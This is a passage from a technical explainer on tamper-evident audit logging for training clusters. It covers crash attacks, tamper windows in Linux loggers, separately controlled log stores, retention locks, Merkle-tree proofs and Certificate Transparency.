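A security proof may no longer apply after a small change to the design. The KennyLoggings paper claims that its design inherits Bellare and Yee's proof, but Hoang and colleagues found that the design uses one value both as the MAC key and as the source of the next key, which that proof does not allow. They did not find an attack, and they think a different, more difficult proof could justify the design. Schneier and Kelsey's construction also uses its key A(j) for both purposes, while QuickLog and Nitro use separate values.

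### Passing off a deletion as a crash

Closing records and aggregate tags both rely on an honest machine always being able to present a complete log with a matching tag, but a crash can make this impossible. It can wipe the newest entries if they are still in a cache, which is temporary memory, or interrupt the machine while it is replacing a key or a tag. Whoever checks the log therefore has to accept some damage at the end of it.

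Blass and Noubir showed in 2017 that an intruder can exploit this tolerance, according to *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019). The intruder deletes the incriminating entries, destroys the keys and crashes the machine, so the result looks like an ordinary failure. An aggregate tag doesn't help, because an ordinary crash could have destroyed the tag too.

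Blass and Noubir's defence, SLiC, encrypts the entries and shuffles their positions in the file, so an intruder who sees the file once cannot tell which entries are newest. Avizheh and colleagues point out that this fails against an insider who watches the file grow. The insider can save a copy, restore it later, delete the keys and crash the machine. SLiC also slows ordinary use, because searching for a word requires decrypting and unshuffling the whole log.

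Avizheh and colleagues argue that if no key can be trusted after a crash, nobody can distinguish an attack from an accident. They keep two keys in a small protected memory that the attacker cannot read until the machine is compromised. The fast key changes with every entry, while the slow key changes at random, on average once every m entries. An ordinary crash may well destroy the fast key, but it rarely happens while the slow key is changing, so they treat a missing slow key as a sign of tampering.

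If an intruder leaves the slow key in place, the person checking the log can test whether that key fits the log's length, allowing for entries lost from the cache. For example, if the cache holds four entries and the log ends at entry 11, the only acceptable slow keys are the latest one in use at entry 11 and any that would have replaced it by entry 15. If the machine holds a later key, someone has shortened the log. The intruder cannot put an older key back, because the machine has destroyed it.

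This defence catches large deletions much more reliably than small ones. Suppose the cache holds c entries and the slow key changes every m entries on average. Avizheh and colleagues show that an intruder who deletes c + x entries succeeds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)^x / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1). With c = 200 and m = 100, this limit is about 0.2% for an intruder who deletes 700 entries, but about 30% for one who deletes 210. Changing the slow key every 10 entries cuts the 30% to under 2%, but makes a genuine crash ten times as likely to destroy both keys and raise a false alarm. Avizheh and colleagues suggest easing this trade-off by using several slow keys that change at different rates.

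No setting protects the last 200 entries, because an ordinary crash could also have destroyed them. Only a copy or a count stored elsewhere can show that they existed. Schneier and Kelsey describe a low-overhead way for machines to do this for each other. One machine sends its latest chain value to another, which records it in its own log and sends back its own latest value. If worker 7 exchanges values with worker 8 and an intruder then cuts worker 7's log back to a point before the exchange, worker 8's log will contain a chain value that no longer appears in worker 7's. The intruder would have to control both workers to remove the contradiction.

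### Who can check the log and who could forge it

Every scheme described so far relies on a shared secret, so anyone who can check the log can also forge it. This is acceptable when one organisation runs both machines. Such a log is much less useful in a dispute between a developer and an outside auditor, because each could accuse the other of forgery and the log could not be used to show who was right.

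Ma and Tsudik reduce the problem by keeping two aggregate tags with different starting keys. An auditor receives one key and can check the log without contacting the trusted machine, which keeps the other key secret. A dishonest auditor could alter the log and deceive other auditors, but the trusted machine would detect the change when it checked the second tag.

Publicly verifiable schemes replace the MAC with a digital signature. The logged machine holds a private key that changes after each entry, while the public key for checking stays the same. Shareholders, regulators or customers can then check the log without being able to forge it. Ma and Tsudik also describe such a scheme, in which a certification authority certifies the machine's public key when the log starts. The number of key changes is fixed in advance, so the machine must use its last private key to sign a new public key.

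The main drawback is computing time. *Efficient, Compromise Resilient and Append-Only Cryptographic Schemes for Secure Audit Logging* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) compares its own scheme, LogFAS, with several others on a 3 GHz server processor. The table shows LogFAS alongside the shared-key schemes and Logcrypt, Holt's earlier public scheme, which does not detect truncation.

| Scheme | Who can check | Who could forge old entries | Time to sign one entry | Time to check 10,000 |
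|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Holders of the starting key | Holders of the starting key | 0.004 ms | 0.02 s |
| Logcrypt | Anyone | Anyone who kept the starting private key | 2.05 ms | 140 s |
| LogFAS | Anyone | The centre that issues the keys | 1.2 ms | 0.1 s |

LogFAS is fast to check because the verifier combines all the signatures and performs only a few slow operations, however long the log is. To detect truncation, it gives each logged machine a set of signed, numbered tokens in advance. The machine publishes token 3 with entry 3 and destroys token 2, so an attacker who cuts the log back to two entries cannot supply token 2. However, a central key generator has to prepare material for every future entry, which took about 51 seconds for 10,000 entries. The generator also creates all the private keys, so it could forge any machine's log. Yavuz and colleagues say they have proved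 the scheme secure against forgery and truncation, but before using it, it is worth checking whether other cryptographers have since tried to break it.

These timings are only a rough guide. Ma and Tsudik tested the same three aggregate signature schemes as Yavuz and colleagues, but the scheme that was slowest to sign in Ma and Tsudik's test was the fastest in Yavuz and colleagues' test, probably because the two groups used different software and hardware. The gap in signing time between shared keys and public signatures is much larger than these differences. LogFAS, for example, takes 300 times as long as a MAC to sign an entry.

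Whether this matters depends on what the machine records. In one test by Hoang and colleagues, a busy web server produced about 10,600 kernel log entries per second. LogFAS takes 1.2 milliseconds to sign each entry on the 2012 processor, so signing one second's entries would take nearly 13 seconds. The training run in the example completes a step every 26 seconds, so signing each step's record with a public signature would take almost none of that time. An operator could use shared keys for the kernel's records and public signatures for the far fewer records that outsiders want to check.

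Neither kind of scheme protects against an owner who cheats from the start. Forward integrity depends on the machine destroying its old keys, but a developer that sets up its own machines can keep a copy of the starting key. It could then rewrite the whole log a year later with valid tags or signatures, and only data it had already sent to an outsider would contradict the new version.

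## The delay before a record is safe

The tamper window is the delay before a record is out of an intruder's reach. On a machine that sends its records to a log store, it usually lasts between a millisecond and a few seconds. Only the newest records are therefore at risk, but these describe the break-in, and investigators need them to learn which flaw the intruder used.

### From system call to log store

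On a Linux machine, a record of a program's activity travels through five stages:

1. A program makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for example to open a file. If the logging rules cover that call, the kernel writes a record of it.
2. The kernel puts the record in a buffer in memory. If records arrive faster than they leave, the buffer fills up and the kernel may drop some.
3. A logging program outside the kernel collects the records and writes them to a file or passes them on for sending. An intruder with root can stop this program, and the records still in the buffer then go nowhere.
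4. The record waits in a queue and crosses the network. If the link fails, the queue grows on the logged machine.
5. The log store receives the record in memory and writes it to disk. If the store crashes between these two steps, the record is lost unless the logged machine kept a copy.

The tamper window ends at the fifth stage, provided that the store lets the logged machine add records but not change them.

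The lines a training program writes about its progress may wait even longer, because many programs collect output in their own memory before passing it to the kernel. Suppose the program in the thirty-day example writes 100 bytes per step and passes on its output in blocks of 4 kilobytes. It would hold back the output of about 40 steps, or almost 18 minutes of training. Developers can avoid this delay by making the program pass on each line immediately.

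### The buffer race

*Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao et al., 2020) reports that on Linux, a record takes 25 to 250 milliseconds to get from the system call to the log. Designers of secure logs had wrongly assumed that a system secures a record as soon as the event happens. An attacker who gets root during the delay can remove the record from the kernel's buffer before the logging program has signed or sent it. The paper demonstrates this with a realistic attack whose steps produced 176 records.

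After this attack, a secure log also had to protect entries before they were signed. Replacing the key after every entry protects only entries that the machine has already signed, and most systems signed them in the logging program, after the wait in the buffer. According to Hoang and colleagues, the attack broke every secure logging system for Linux except the one that Paccagnella's group built in response. Hoang and colleagues also report that the delay grows with the load on the machine, so an attacker can lengthen it by causing a burst of activity.

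Paccagnella and colleagues call the new requirement *synchronous integrity*, which means that the system secures each record as it creates it. Their system, KennyLoggings, does this inside the kernel. The kernel carries out the system call, writes the record and attaches a MAC before putting the record in the buffer. This adds 340 nanoseconds per event. The shortest wait they measured in the buffer is more than 70,000 times as long. An intruder who gets root while the record is in the buffer can still delete it, but the deletion is now detectable.

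Paccagnella and colleagues report that KennyLoggings slowed applications that produce many records by 8% to 11%. The slowdown grows when many programs run at once, because the kernel signs records one at a time and the programs have to queue. The researchers' slides show delays 20% to 48% longer than on ordinary Linux in a test that read a single byte with up to eight threads (parallel strands of work). QuickLog2 signs records faster, taking 205 nanoseconds for a 256-byte record on Hoang and colleagues' server, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

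### How quickly an intruder can get root

How short a tamper window must be depends on how long a break-in takes. Mishra and Sekar measured both durations in the WinSeal study, accepted at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

They considered 15 recent flaws that let an ordinary user of Ubuntu Linux gain root access, and timed each attack from launch until it shut down the logging program. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds.

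Mishra and Sekar then measured the tamper windows of three loggers that run on ordinary hardware: auditd, the standard Linux audit program; sysdig, a monitoring tool; and eAudit, a research system that Sekar helped build. They used up to eight cores of a 12-core desktop processor. Once a second, a script recorded the time and the length of the log, and they later looked up the newest record in the log at that time. If the script ran at 12:00:10 and the newest record was from 12:00:07, the window was three seconds. For high load they ran a simulated mail server on eight cores, and for low load they left the machine idle.

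| Logger | Window under high load | Window under low load |
|---|---|---|
| auditd | 1 to 10 seconds | Much shorter, but longer than the fastest attacks |
| sysdig | 1 to 10 seconds | Much shorter, but longer than the fastest attacks |
| eAudit | About 75 ms | Typically 7 seconds, occasionally almost 100 |
| WinSeal | Typically under 1 ms | Typically 3.6 ms |

The figures for the three older loggers include only the delay before a record reached the log file. If that file is on the logged machine, the full delay also includes the time to send the record to a store.

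auditd and sysdig fall behind when the machine is busy, as one would expect. eAudit does the opposite, and Mishra and Sekar noticed this only because their script once failed to start the workload. eAudit gives each processor core its own small cache, which it empties when the cache is full or 16 milliseconds old. But only the core that owns a cache checks its age, and on a quiet machine some cores do nothing for many seconds. Their last few records stay in the cache until they wake up.

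WinSeal is a modified version of eAudit in which any core can empty any cache. Each time a core handles a system call, it also checks one other core's cache, in rotation. A quiet machine makes too few system calls for this to work well, so a background program also wakes every two milliseconds and has the kernel empty any old caches the rotation has not already covered. Mishra and Sekar put WinSeal's window at 0.7 to 5 milliseconds, with peaks below 10.

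Since the fastest attack took 8 milliseconds, an intruder could occasionally finish within one of these peaks. More often, records of the early part of the attack would already be on the server, and the intruder could erase only those from the last few milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar accept that someone may find an attack that takes less than a millisecond, which is one reason WinSeal can also attach tags to its records.

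### Why the overhead figures disagree

WinSeal made Mishra and Sekar's test programs take 9.5% longer on average, or 15% with tags. eAudit alone added 8.4%, so most of the slowdown comes from recording the system calls.

Their figures put the overhead of two older systems, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, at 500% or more on one core and about 3,000% on eight. At 3,000%, a one-minute job would take about half an hour. The developers of both systems had reported overheads of around 10%.

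Most of the difference comes from the workload. The QuickLog2 evaluation used a database that served one client and produced about 4,000 records per second. Mishra and Sekar ran more clients as they added cores, and their record rates were orders of magnitude higher. When they reduced the load to the levels in the original papers, they also got overheads in the 10% range. At high rates, signing one record at a time becomes a bottleneck, and adding cores only lengthens the queue. WinSeal avoids most of this bottleneck because only the record numbers have to be assigned in order, and the cores can then compute the tags in parallel.

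The older systems also had two disadvantages that have little to do with signing. They are built on auditd, which added 40% to 350% overhead by itself. They also need old versions of Linux, so Mishra and Sekar had to run them in virtual machines, although running WinSeal in one added only about 5%.

Both sets of figures can therefore be right, and an operator should first measure how many records a machine produces. A server that produces 4,000 records per second could run QuickLog2 without much trouble. The 3,000% figure applies to machines that make system calls almost constantly, and a training worker that spends most of its time on arithmetic may make far fewer calls.

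### Lost records and Nitro

A logger can also fall behind and drop records without slowing the machine much. Zhao and colleagues measured these losses in Nitro and three other systems, using seven stress tests with 16 threads each.

| System | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with signing added | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 lost the least data in the Linux kernel compilation test and more than 90% in the other six tests. It often crashed the machine in the mail-server test. These results are unlikely to reflect a rival's unfair testing, because Hoang is an author of both systems. A log that loses 98% of its data is of little use to investigators, even if every surviving tag is valid.

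Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than earlier systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with ordinary applications. Each core signs its own records, which averaged 24 bytes in the mail-server test, compared with 850 for auditd.

Nitro also saves time by moving records less often. It empties the cores' caches every 200 milliseconds and passes the records to the logging program once a second. Zhao and colleagues argue that a signed record is no safer on the local disk than in memory, since an intruder with root can delete it from either. Mishra and Sekar object that an intruder who only wants to hide the details of an attack can erase more than a second of records and accept that someone will notice the deletion. They put Nitro's tamper window at a thousand times WinSeal's, and its overhead at 6% compared with WinSeal's 15%.

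That overhead comparison is rough because Zhao and colleagues measured processor time, whereas Mishra and Sekar measured how long the programs took to finish. The choice between the two systems depends less on overhead than on whether the operator needs the last second of records or only needs to know that someone deleted them.

### Hardware that takes records out of reach

Making every program wait until its record is in safe storage would be the simplest way to close the tamper window, but Ahmad, Lee and Peinado explain in *HARDLOG* why this is too slow. On their machine, writing one 512-byte block to a fast drive took 19.4 microseconds, which allows about 54,000 blocks per second. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records per second. Writing a megabyte at a time was up to 78 times as fast, so loggers collect records into batches.

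HardLog, a system by Ahmad and colleagues, pauses a program only at 11 system calls that attackers commonly use to take control, such as those that start a program or change its permissions. Before the kernel carries out one of these calls, HardLog sends all waiting records to a separate device plugged into the machine and waits for confirmation. Other calls, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately, and their records reach the device within 15 milliseconds. The device accepts only additions, except that an administrator with the right key can delete records.

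The 15-millisecond limit depends on the size of the buffer. In the worst case, a record arrives just after the logger has started to send a full buffer, so it waits while the logger sends that buffer and then the next one. Ahmad and colleagues write this delay as 2t + c, where t is the time to send a full buffer and get a reply, and c is a small fixed delay to free up the hardware. A one-megabyte buffer takes about 6 milliseconds to send, so the longest delay should be about 12 milliseconds plus c. They ran 12 threads that produced records as fast as possible, repeated this 1,000 times, and never saw a delay above 15 milliseconds. With a ten-megabyte buffer, the longest delay was 83 milliseconds.

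Ahmad and colleagues considered 15 milliseconds safe because the attacks they knew of took hundreds of milliseconds. Mishra and Sekar's timings weaken that argument because two of their three fastest attacks finished sooner. HardLog protects records better by waiting before dangerous calls, which works however fast the attack is if the attacker has to make one of those calls to take over. An attack that takes control through an ordinary call could still erase up to 15 milliseconds of records.

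HardLog slowed eight common applications by 6.3% on average, compared with 9.5% for auditd. The slowdown varied widely between applications, and the database Redis, which makes system calls constantly, ran 48% slower. The parts for the prototype device cost $120 at retail.

OmniLog, published in 2023, uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the operating system cannot read or change. As Mishra and Sekar describe it, OmniLog interrupts each system call and copies the record into this protected area before the call continues. No record waits in an ordinary buffer, but the interruptions and copying add a lot of overhead on a busy machine. Mishra and Sekar lacked the hardware to test OmniLog or HardLog, so they compared published results by expressing each system's overhead as a share of auditd's. The shares were 3.3% for WinSeal with tags, 10% for OmniLog and 56% for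 HardLog. The workloads differed, so these figures support only the conclusion that special hardware is not necessarily faster.

| Design | What it prevents | What it only detects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate remote streaming (WinSeal without tags) | Changes to records older than about 5 ms | Nothing | 9.5% more running time, and a fast link that is always on |
| Dedicated hardware (HardLog) | Changes to all records made before a dangerous call, and to others after 15 ms | Nothing | 6.3% on ordinary applications, a device for each machine, and changes to the kernel |
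| Trusted execution (OmniLog) | Changes to each record once it is in the protected area | Nothing | About a tenth of auditd's overhead, and special hardware |
| Tags with later upload (Nitro) | Nothing until the upload | Changes to signed records, and their deletion | About 6% by Mishra and Sekar's estimate, and the contents of deleted records |

An operator can combine these designs. WinSeal with tags prevents changes to records older than a few milliseconds and detects changes to newer ones. This adds 15% to the running time. HardLog and OmniLog keep their records on the logged machine, so somebody still has to fetch them. If an intruder cuts off a machine that uses HardLog, the administrator may have to recover the machine before reading the device.

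### Sequence numbers, heartbeats and acknowledgements

A log store also has to detect missing records. If the logged machine numbers its records and the store receives 500 and then 503, records 501 and 502 are missing. WinSeal chooses each record's signing key by the record's number, so record 503 can still be checked without them. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one lost record puts the keys out of sync, so every later check fails.

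Mishra and Sekar point out that if a logging system tolerates gaps, an attacker without root could overload the machine until it drops some records of the attack. They let administrators decide whether to treat a missing record as a sign of intrusion.

Sequence numbers cannot reveal truncation, because a gap is visible only when a later record arrives. If nothing follows record 500, the machine may be idle, disconnected or controlled by an intruder. A heartbeat, a short signed record sent every second with the latest sequence number, narrows down the possibilities and lets the store detect a problem within a second or two. On a machine that produces thousands of records per second, the extra record adds almost no load.

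An intruder with root can keep the heartbeats going only by leaving the logger running or imitating it.

The store sends back the highest record number up to which it has every record, and the logged machine keeps its own copy of each record until the store has confirmed it. The confirmation should mean that the records are on disk. An ordinary network acknowledgement shows only that the other computer has received the data, which a crash could still destroy. HardLog's device confirms records while they are still in memory because this is faster. The design therefore includes about a second of backup power so that the device can save them if someone cuts the electricity.

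WinSeal also uses confirmations to protect its keys. It replaces the secret used to derive them, by default every 65,536 records, and sends the new secret to the server inside the log. It starts using the new secret only after the server confirms it, so a network failure cannot leave the server with records it is unable to check.

### Halting or buffering

When the link to the store fails, the logged machine can stop working or keep working and save up its records. Stopping limits how many records an intruder could delete. When its buffer or device is full, HardLog pauses any program that makes a logged system call. No record is lost, but the pauses can bring the machine to a standstill. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could deliberately slow a machine down by flooding it with events, and they suggest limiting how many events a program may cause per second.

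Halting a training run can be very expensive because the workers usually depend on one another's results, so a single paused worker may hold up the whole cluster. Buffering keeps the run going but leaves every unsent record where an intruder could alter or delete it.

An operator could also apply HardLog's distinction to a remote store. During an outage, the worker would continue its calculations and buffer the records, but it would not start new programs or change permissions until the store had confirmed all earlier records. Administrators would need an exception to this rule, because they may have to start a program to repair the link, and the exception would need its own protection.

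### A two-second outage

Suppose one worker in the thirty-day example produces 20,000 records per second and normally has a tamper window of 5 milliseconds. An intruder could then tamper with about 100 records at any time. The link fails at 12:00:00 and returns at 12:00:02. An intruder launches an attack at 12:00:01 and gains root 10 milliseconds later.

The worker makes about 200 records during the attack. With a working link, about half of them would have reached the store before the intruder got root. Because of the outage, none of them have left the machine, and neither have the 20,100 records before them. The worker's logging system determines what happens next.

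**Buffering without tags.** The intruder replaces the 200 records with harmless ones that have the same sequence numbers. When the link returns, the store receives a complete backlog, and nothing in it reveals the change.

**Buffering with tags.** If the last record to arrive before the outage was number 1,000,000, the attack produced records 1,020,101 to 1,020,300. The worker has destroyed the keys for those records, so the intruder can delete them but cannot replace them. The store detects a gap of 200 records, and investigators can tell roughly when the attack happened from the timestamps on either side. The timestamps before the gap are more reliable, because the intruder could have invented the later ones.

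The intruder may hope that the operators will blame the outage for the gap. The operators can test this explanation by calculating how much buffer space the worker needed. Two seconds of records take up 34 megabytes at auditd's 850 bytes per record, and less than one megabyte at Nitro's 24 bytes. If the worker has a 64-megabyte buffer, as Nitro does, it could have held all these records, and the gap deserves an investigation.

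**Halting when the buffer is full.** With a one-megabyte buffer and 850-byte records, the worker stops about 60 milliseconds into the outage. The attacker cannot make any logged system calls until the link returns and the buffer starts to empty. The worker loses about two seconds, which hardly matters when a training step takes 26 seconds, but a two-hour outage would stop it for two hours and might hold up the rest of the cluster.

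**Holding back only dangerous calls.** The worker continues training, but any call to start a program or change permissions has to wait until the store has received the earlier records. The intruder then cannot erase them. An attack that needs no such call would succeed, as in the buffering cases.

A worker that buffers its records remains exposed for a while after the link returns. By 12:00:02 it has about 40,000 records waiting, and it keeps producing 20,000 per second. If the link can carry 60,000 per second, the worker needs another second to catch up. An intruder who gets root at 12:00:02.5 would still find about 20,000 unsent records.

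Heartbeats sent every second would let the store detect that the worker had gone silent, but operators would soon start to ignore alarms raised after every two-second interruption. The store can instead save the arrival time of each record. Investigators could later see that the records from these two seconds arrived late, and that an intruder had time to delete them or, if they had no tags, to rewrite them.

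## A store under separate control, and how to check it

Sending a record away within milliseconds helps only if the intruder cannot also reach the log store. Ahmad and colleagues cite a finding that forensic analysts discovered signs of log tampering in 72% of the attacks they investigated. The store will withstand tampering only if it doesn't depend on any machine, password or administrator the intruder has taken over.

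### Degrees of independence

In the weakest arrangement, the log store is a separate machine that accepts the same logins as the workers. An intruder with root on a worker may find an administrator's key there and use it to enter the store. Separate credentials close that route, because the only log-store credential kept on the training machines can add records but do nothing else. But if the same people run both systems, one of them could still alter the records or enter both passwords on a fake login page.

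If the training pipeline and the log store have separate administrators, nobody who can change a training run can also change its log. The company's management can still give both teams orders, so only a separate organisation can protect the log from the company itself.

| What is separate | Whom this stops | Who can still alter stored records |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | An intruder with root on a worker who finds no usable login | Anyone with a login that works on both systems |
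| Credentials | An intruder who steals any key from the training machines | An administrator of both systems, or someone who robs or tricks them |
| Administrators | A single dishonest administrator | Management, or two administrators working together |
| Organisation | The developer company | The outside keeper, alone or with the company |

Hidden links can undo a formal separation of control. Two teams may log in through the same company-wide sign-on service, and an intruder who controls that service can log in as anyone. The same help desk may reset both teams' passwords. A contract may oblige an outside keeper to delete data when the customer asks. To find such links, an operator can ask who could delete last month's records today, and then whether the suspect could impersonate, instruct or pay that person.

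### A stolen administrator credential

Suppose the company in the thirty-day example rents its workers from a cloud provider and keeps the log store in the same cloud account. The workers' credential only lets them add files to the store, so an intruder with root on a worker cannot change or delete the records from the first 18 days.

An intruder might instead steal the account administrator's credential from a laptop. That credential controls the workers, the store and the permissions that separate them. The intruder can use it to gain the right to delete files, then remove the records of the break-in and any older versions the store has kept. They can also point the workers at a new, empty store. The provider's record of administrators' actions would show all this, but the intruder can delete that too if the company keeps its only copy in the same account. This intruder can therefore tamper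 with records at any time, whereas one with root on a worker has a tamper window of only a few milliseconds.

Putting the store in a second cloud account solves the problem if no credential from the first account works in the second. But many companies manage all their accounts from one master account, so a stolen master credential would give access to both.

### Append-only interfaces, write-once storage and retention locks

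An append-only interface allows clients to add records but not to change or delete them. It also has to reject a new file with the same name as an existing one, or an intruder could erase a record by overwriting it. These restrictions apply only to requests made through the interface, and the store's administrator can usually log in to the underlying machine and edit the files directly.

Write-once storage is meant to prevent changes to saved log entries at the storage level. Ahmad and colleagues find commercial write-once drives awkward for protecting logs on a remote machine. Somebody has to replace each full drive by hand. An administrator also has to read the log through the machine's operating system, and if an intruder controls that system, nothing proves that the data came from the drive. Many products sold as write-once storage use ordinary hard disks and block changes only in software,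 so an insider with full privileges and physical access can get around the restriction.

Cloud providers offer retention locks, which prevent a file from being deleted before a set date. If administrators can lift the lock, it doesn't protect against a stolen administrator credential. A stricter lock, which even the account's owner can't lift, would have saved the first 18 days of records in the example. The provider's staff may still be able to override it, as might someone who can close the account. Someone who can destroy the files' encryption key might also defeat the lock, since the preserved data would be unreadable.

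The lock also has to last until the operators discover an intrusion. In the example, a 14-day lock on files written on day 18 expires on day 32, but the operators don't discover the intrusion until day 41, so the intruder could wait for the lock to expire. A one-year lock would be safer, but the operators would have to store everything for a year, including anything an intruder sent.

### Junk, forgeries and secrets

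An intruder who can only add records can still cause others to be lost by filling the store. A worker that produces 20,000 records per second at auditd's 850 bytes each sends about 1.5 terabytes a day, and an intruder who sends ten times as much uses about 15 terabytes a day. If the store makes room by deleting its oldest records, the flood erases evidence that the intruder could not delete directly. If the store refuses new records when full, it loses the ones other workers send.

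A store can limit the harm from a flood of records by giving each machine its own quota, so that a flood from worker 7 uses up only worker 7's space. Once that space is full, the store will also refuse worker 7's genuine records, so it should record when the refusals started and raise an alarm.

Forged entries are harder to notice. An intruder who copies worker 7's credential can use it from another computer while worker 7 runs normally and sends true records. The store then receives two different records with the same sequence number. It should keep both, with the arrival time and network address of each, because the first to arrive may be the forgery. It should also take the sender's name from the credential and ignore any name in the record. Otherwise one stolen credential lets an intruder forge records from any worker. If the workers tag their records with keys that change after each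 entry, the forger needs the current key as well as the credential.

Logs also collect secrets, such as passwords typed on a command line, access tokens in web addresses, and users' questions to a model. A log store gathers these from every machine in one place, and an append-only one keeps them. Engineers can filter records before sending them, but a filter catches only the kinds of secret its designers thought of.

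Alternatively, the worker can encrypt its records with a key that the store does not have. If a password leaks into the log, destroying the key makes the password unreadable, and the hashes of the encrypted records still match. But anyone who can destroy the key can make the log's contents unreadable, so the key's custodians must be as independent as the store's.

### Merkle trees

An outsider may want to check that the operator of even a well-separated store has not altered the log. This is slow with a hash chain, because an auditor may have to go through every later record to check one old record against the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data in a log of 80 million events, compared with 3 kilobytes for their tree-based log.

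A Merkle tree hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. With eight records, h(3) is the hash of record 3, h(3–4) is the hash of h(3) and h(4) joined, and so on up to the root, h(1–8).

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h(1–8) |
| Groups of four | h(1–4), h(5–8) |
| Pairs | h(1–2), h(3–4), h(5–6), h(7–8) |
| Records | h(1), h(2), h(3), h(4), h(5), h(6), h(7), h(8) |

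The keeper signs the root and the number of records, which gives a signed tree head. An *inclusion proof* then shows that a given record is in the log that this tree head describes. For record 3, the proof consists of three hashes: h(4), h(1–2) and h(5–8). The auditor checks it as follows:

1. Hash record 3 to get h(3).
2. Hash h(3) with h(4) to get h(3–4).
3. Hash h(1–2) with h(3–4) to get h(1–4).
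4. Hash h(1–4) with h(5–8) and compare the result with the signed root.

If the keeper has changed record 3, the last comparison fails. Crosby and Wallach put a 0 in front of each record and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of 80 million records needs 27 hashes.

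A *consistency proof* shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the signed root, h(1–4), when the log had four records. When the log reaches eight records, the keeper sends a single hash, h(5–8). The auditor hashes h(1–4) with h(5–8) and compares the result with the new root. If the keeper has since altered record 2, the new tree contains a different h(1–4), and no value of h(5–8) will combine with the saved root to produce the new one.

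One hash is enough here because the old root is still part of the new tree. Going from six records to eight takes three hashes, h(1–4), h(5–6) and h(7–8). The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. After verifying the proof, the auditor needs to keep only the new tree head, so checking a log for years requires hardly any storage.

Both kinds of proof are necessary. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in a log the keeper has signed, but the keeper may have signed several different logs. Crosby and Wallach warn that if the keeper knows nobody will check a particular tree head against a later one, it can rewrite the log that the tree head covers without being noticed. They conclude that every tree head must have some chance of being audited.

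Consistency proofs do not show that the keeper still has the records. A keeper could delete the text of record 3, keep h(3), and pass every consistency check. Auditors can catch this by requesting records at random. If the keeper has lost or destroyed 100 records and the auditors request 1% of the log, they have about a 63% chance of requesting at least one missing record. If the keeper has destroyed a single incriminating record, the chance is only 1%, so a second copy of the log elsewhere protects that record much better.

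### What checking costs

Crosby and Wallach tested a prototype on a 2007 desktop computer. They collected four million log entries from thirteen servers in their department and replayed them 20 times to get 80 million. The entries took up 14.0 gigabytes, and the tree, which also stored details for searching, took up another 13.6 gigabytes.

| Task | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Add a record and sign a new tree head | 1,750 |
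| The same, with signing done elsewhere | 10,500 |
| Add a record only | 38,000 |
| Produce a consistency proof | 10,500 to 18,000 |
| Produce an inclusion proof for a recent record | 8,600 |
| Produce an inclusion proof for any record | 32 |

Signing took 83% of the processor time needed to add a record. Producing proofs was slow because the full log did not fit in memory, so the parts of each proof had to be read from disk. Newer drives would make this much faster. An auditor's machine could do the mathematics to verify 9,000 proofs per second, but the program that read the proofs could handle only 480 per second.

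The servers in the test produced about ten records per second. The prototype could not keep up with a single worker that produces 20,000 records per second. Each worker could instead build a small tree from each second's records and send only the tree's root to the main log. At one root per second, even the 2007 machine could serve 1,750 workers. The inclusion proof for a single record would need about 15 extra hashes to link the record to its batch's root, and the log would commit to each record up to a second later than without batching.

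The tree can also help the keeper delete junk records. Crosby and Wallach attach attributes to each record, such as its source and importance, and combine them on the way up to the root. The keeper can then delete a whole branch and use the combined attributes to show that it contained nothing the rules required keeping. In one test, they deleted everything except one server's records, leaving a log with 1.92% of the records and 2.29% of the original tree's size. Auditors have to finish any checks that involve a stretch of the log before it is deleted, because the keeper can't produce proofs for tree heads from within that stretch afterward.

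### Certificate Transparency

The Web has used this method for years to check certification authorities, the companies that vouch for websites. A browser accepts a site as genuine if an authority has signed a certificate for it. A careless, dishonest or hacked authority can sign a certificate for a bank's site and give it to a criminal. Certificate Transparency has authorities submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. The system uses Merkle trees as Crosby and Wallach described them, according to *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014). Its original specification, RFC 6962, dates from 2013, and version 2.0, RFC 9162, from 2021.

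When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed time. The certificate authority can use the certificate immediately, and browsers check the promise instead of an inclusion proof. A dishonest log operator could therefore issue the promise and never add the certificate, so someone has to check the log later to catch this. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy limits the delay to one minute for the newer kind of log it has accepted since April 2025.

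These newer logs publish their trees as ordinary files, called tiles. The server only has to hand out files, and readers compute the proofs themselves. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, the authority has two production logs of this type and has retired its RFC 6962 logs. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that Chrome and Apple's Safari added IPng's tile-based logs to their trusted lists in October 2025.

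Tiles have also made it easier to log other things. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) adds a tile-based log to a server that looks up encryption keys by email address, using fewer than 500 lines of code. Each answer comes with an inclusion proof and a signed tree head, and the user's program checks both without contacting the log again. If the operator gives someone a false key for a victim's address, that key has to stay in the log, where the victim can find it.

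Valsorda stresses that such a log is useless unless somebody reads it. The operator can prove that the log contains a false key as easily as a true one. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* likewise separates checks on the operator from checks on the entries, and warns that people often do some of these checks and assume they have done them all.

### Split views

All the proofs so far compare one tree head with another, so they depend on the auditor having the same tree heads as everyone else. Suppose record 6 in the eight-record log is an entry for an engineer's account gaining root access. The keeper builds a second version in which record 6 is an entry for a routine disk check, and signs a tree head for each version. The keeper then gives the company's auditor the first version and its customers the second. Both groups get valid inclusion proofs. They also get valid consistency proofs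 from the four-record log, because the two versions are identical through record 5.

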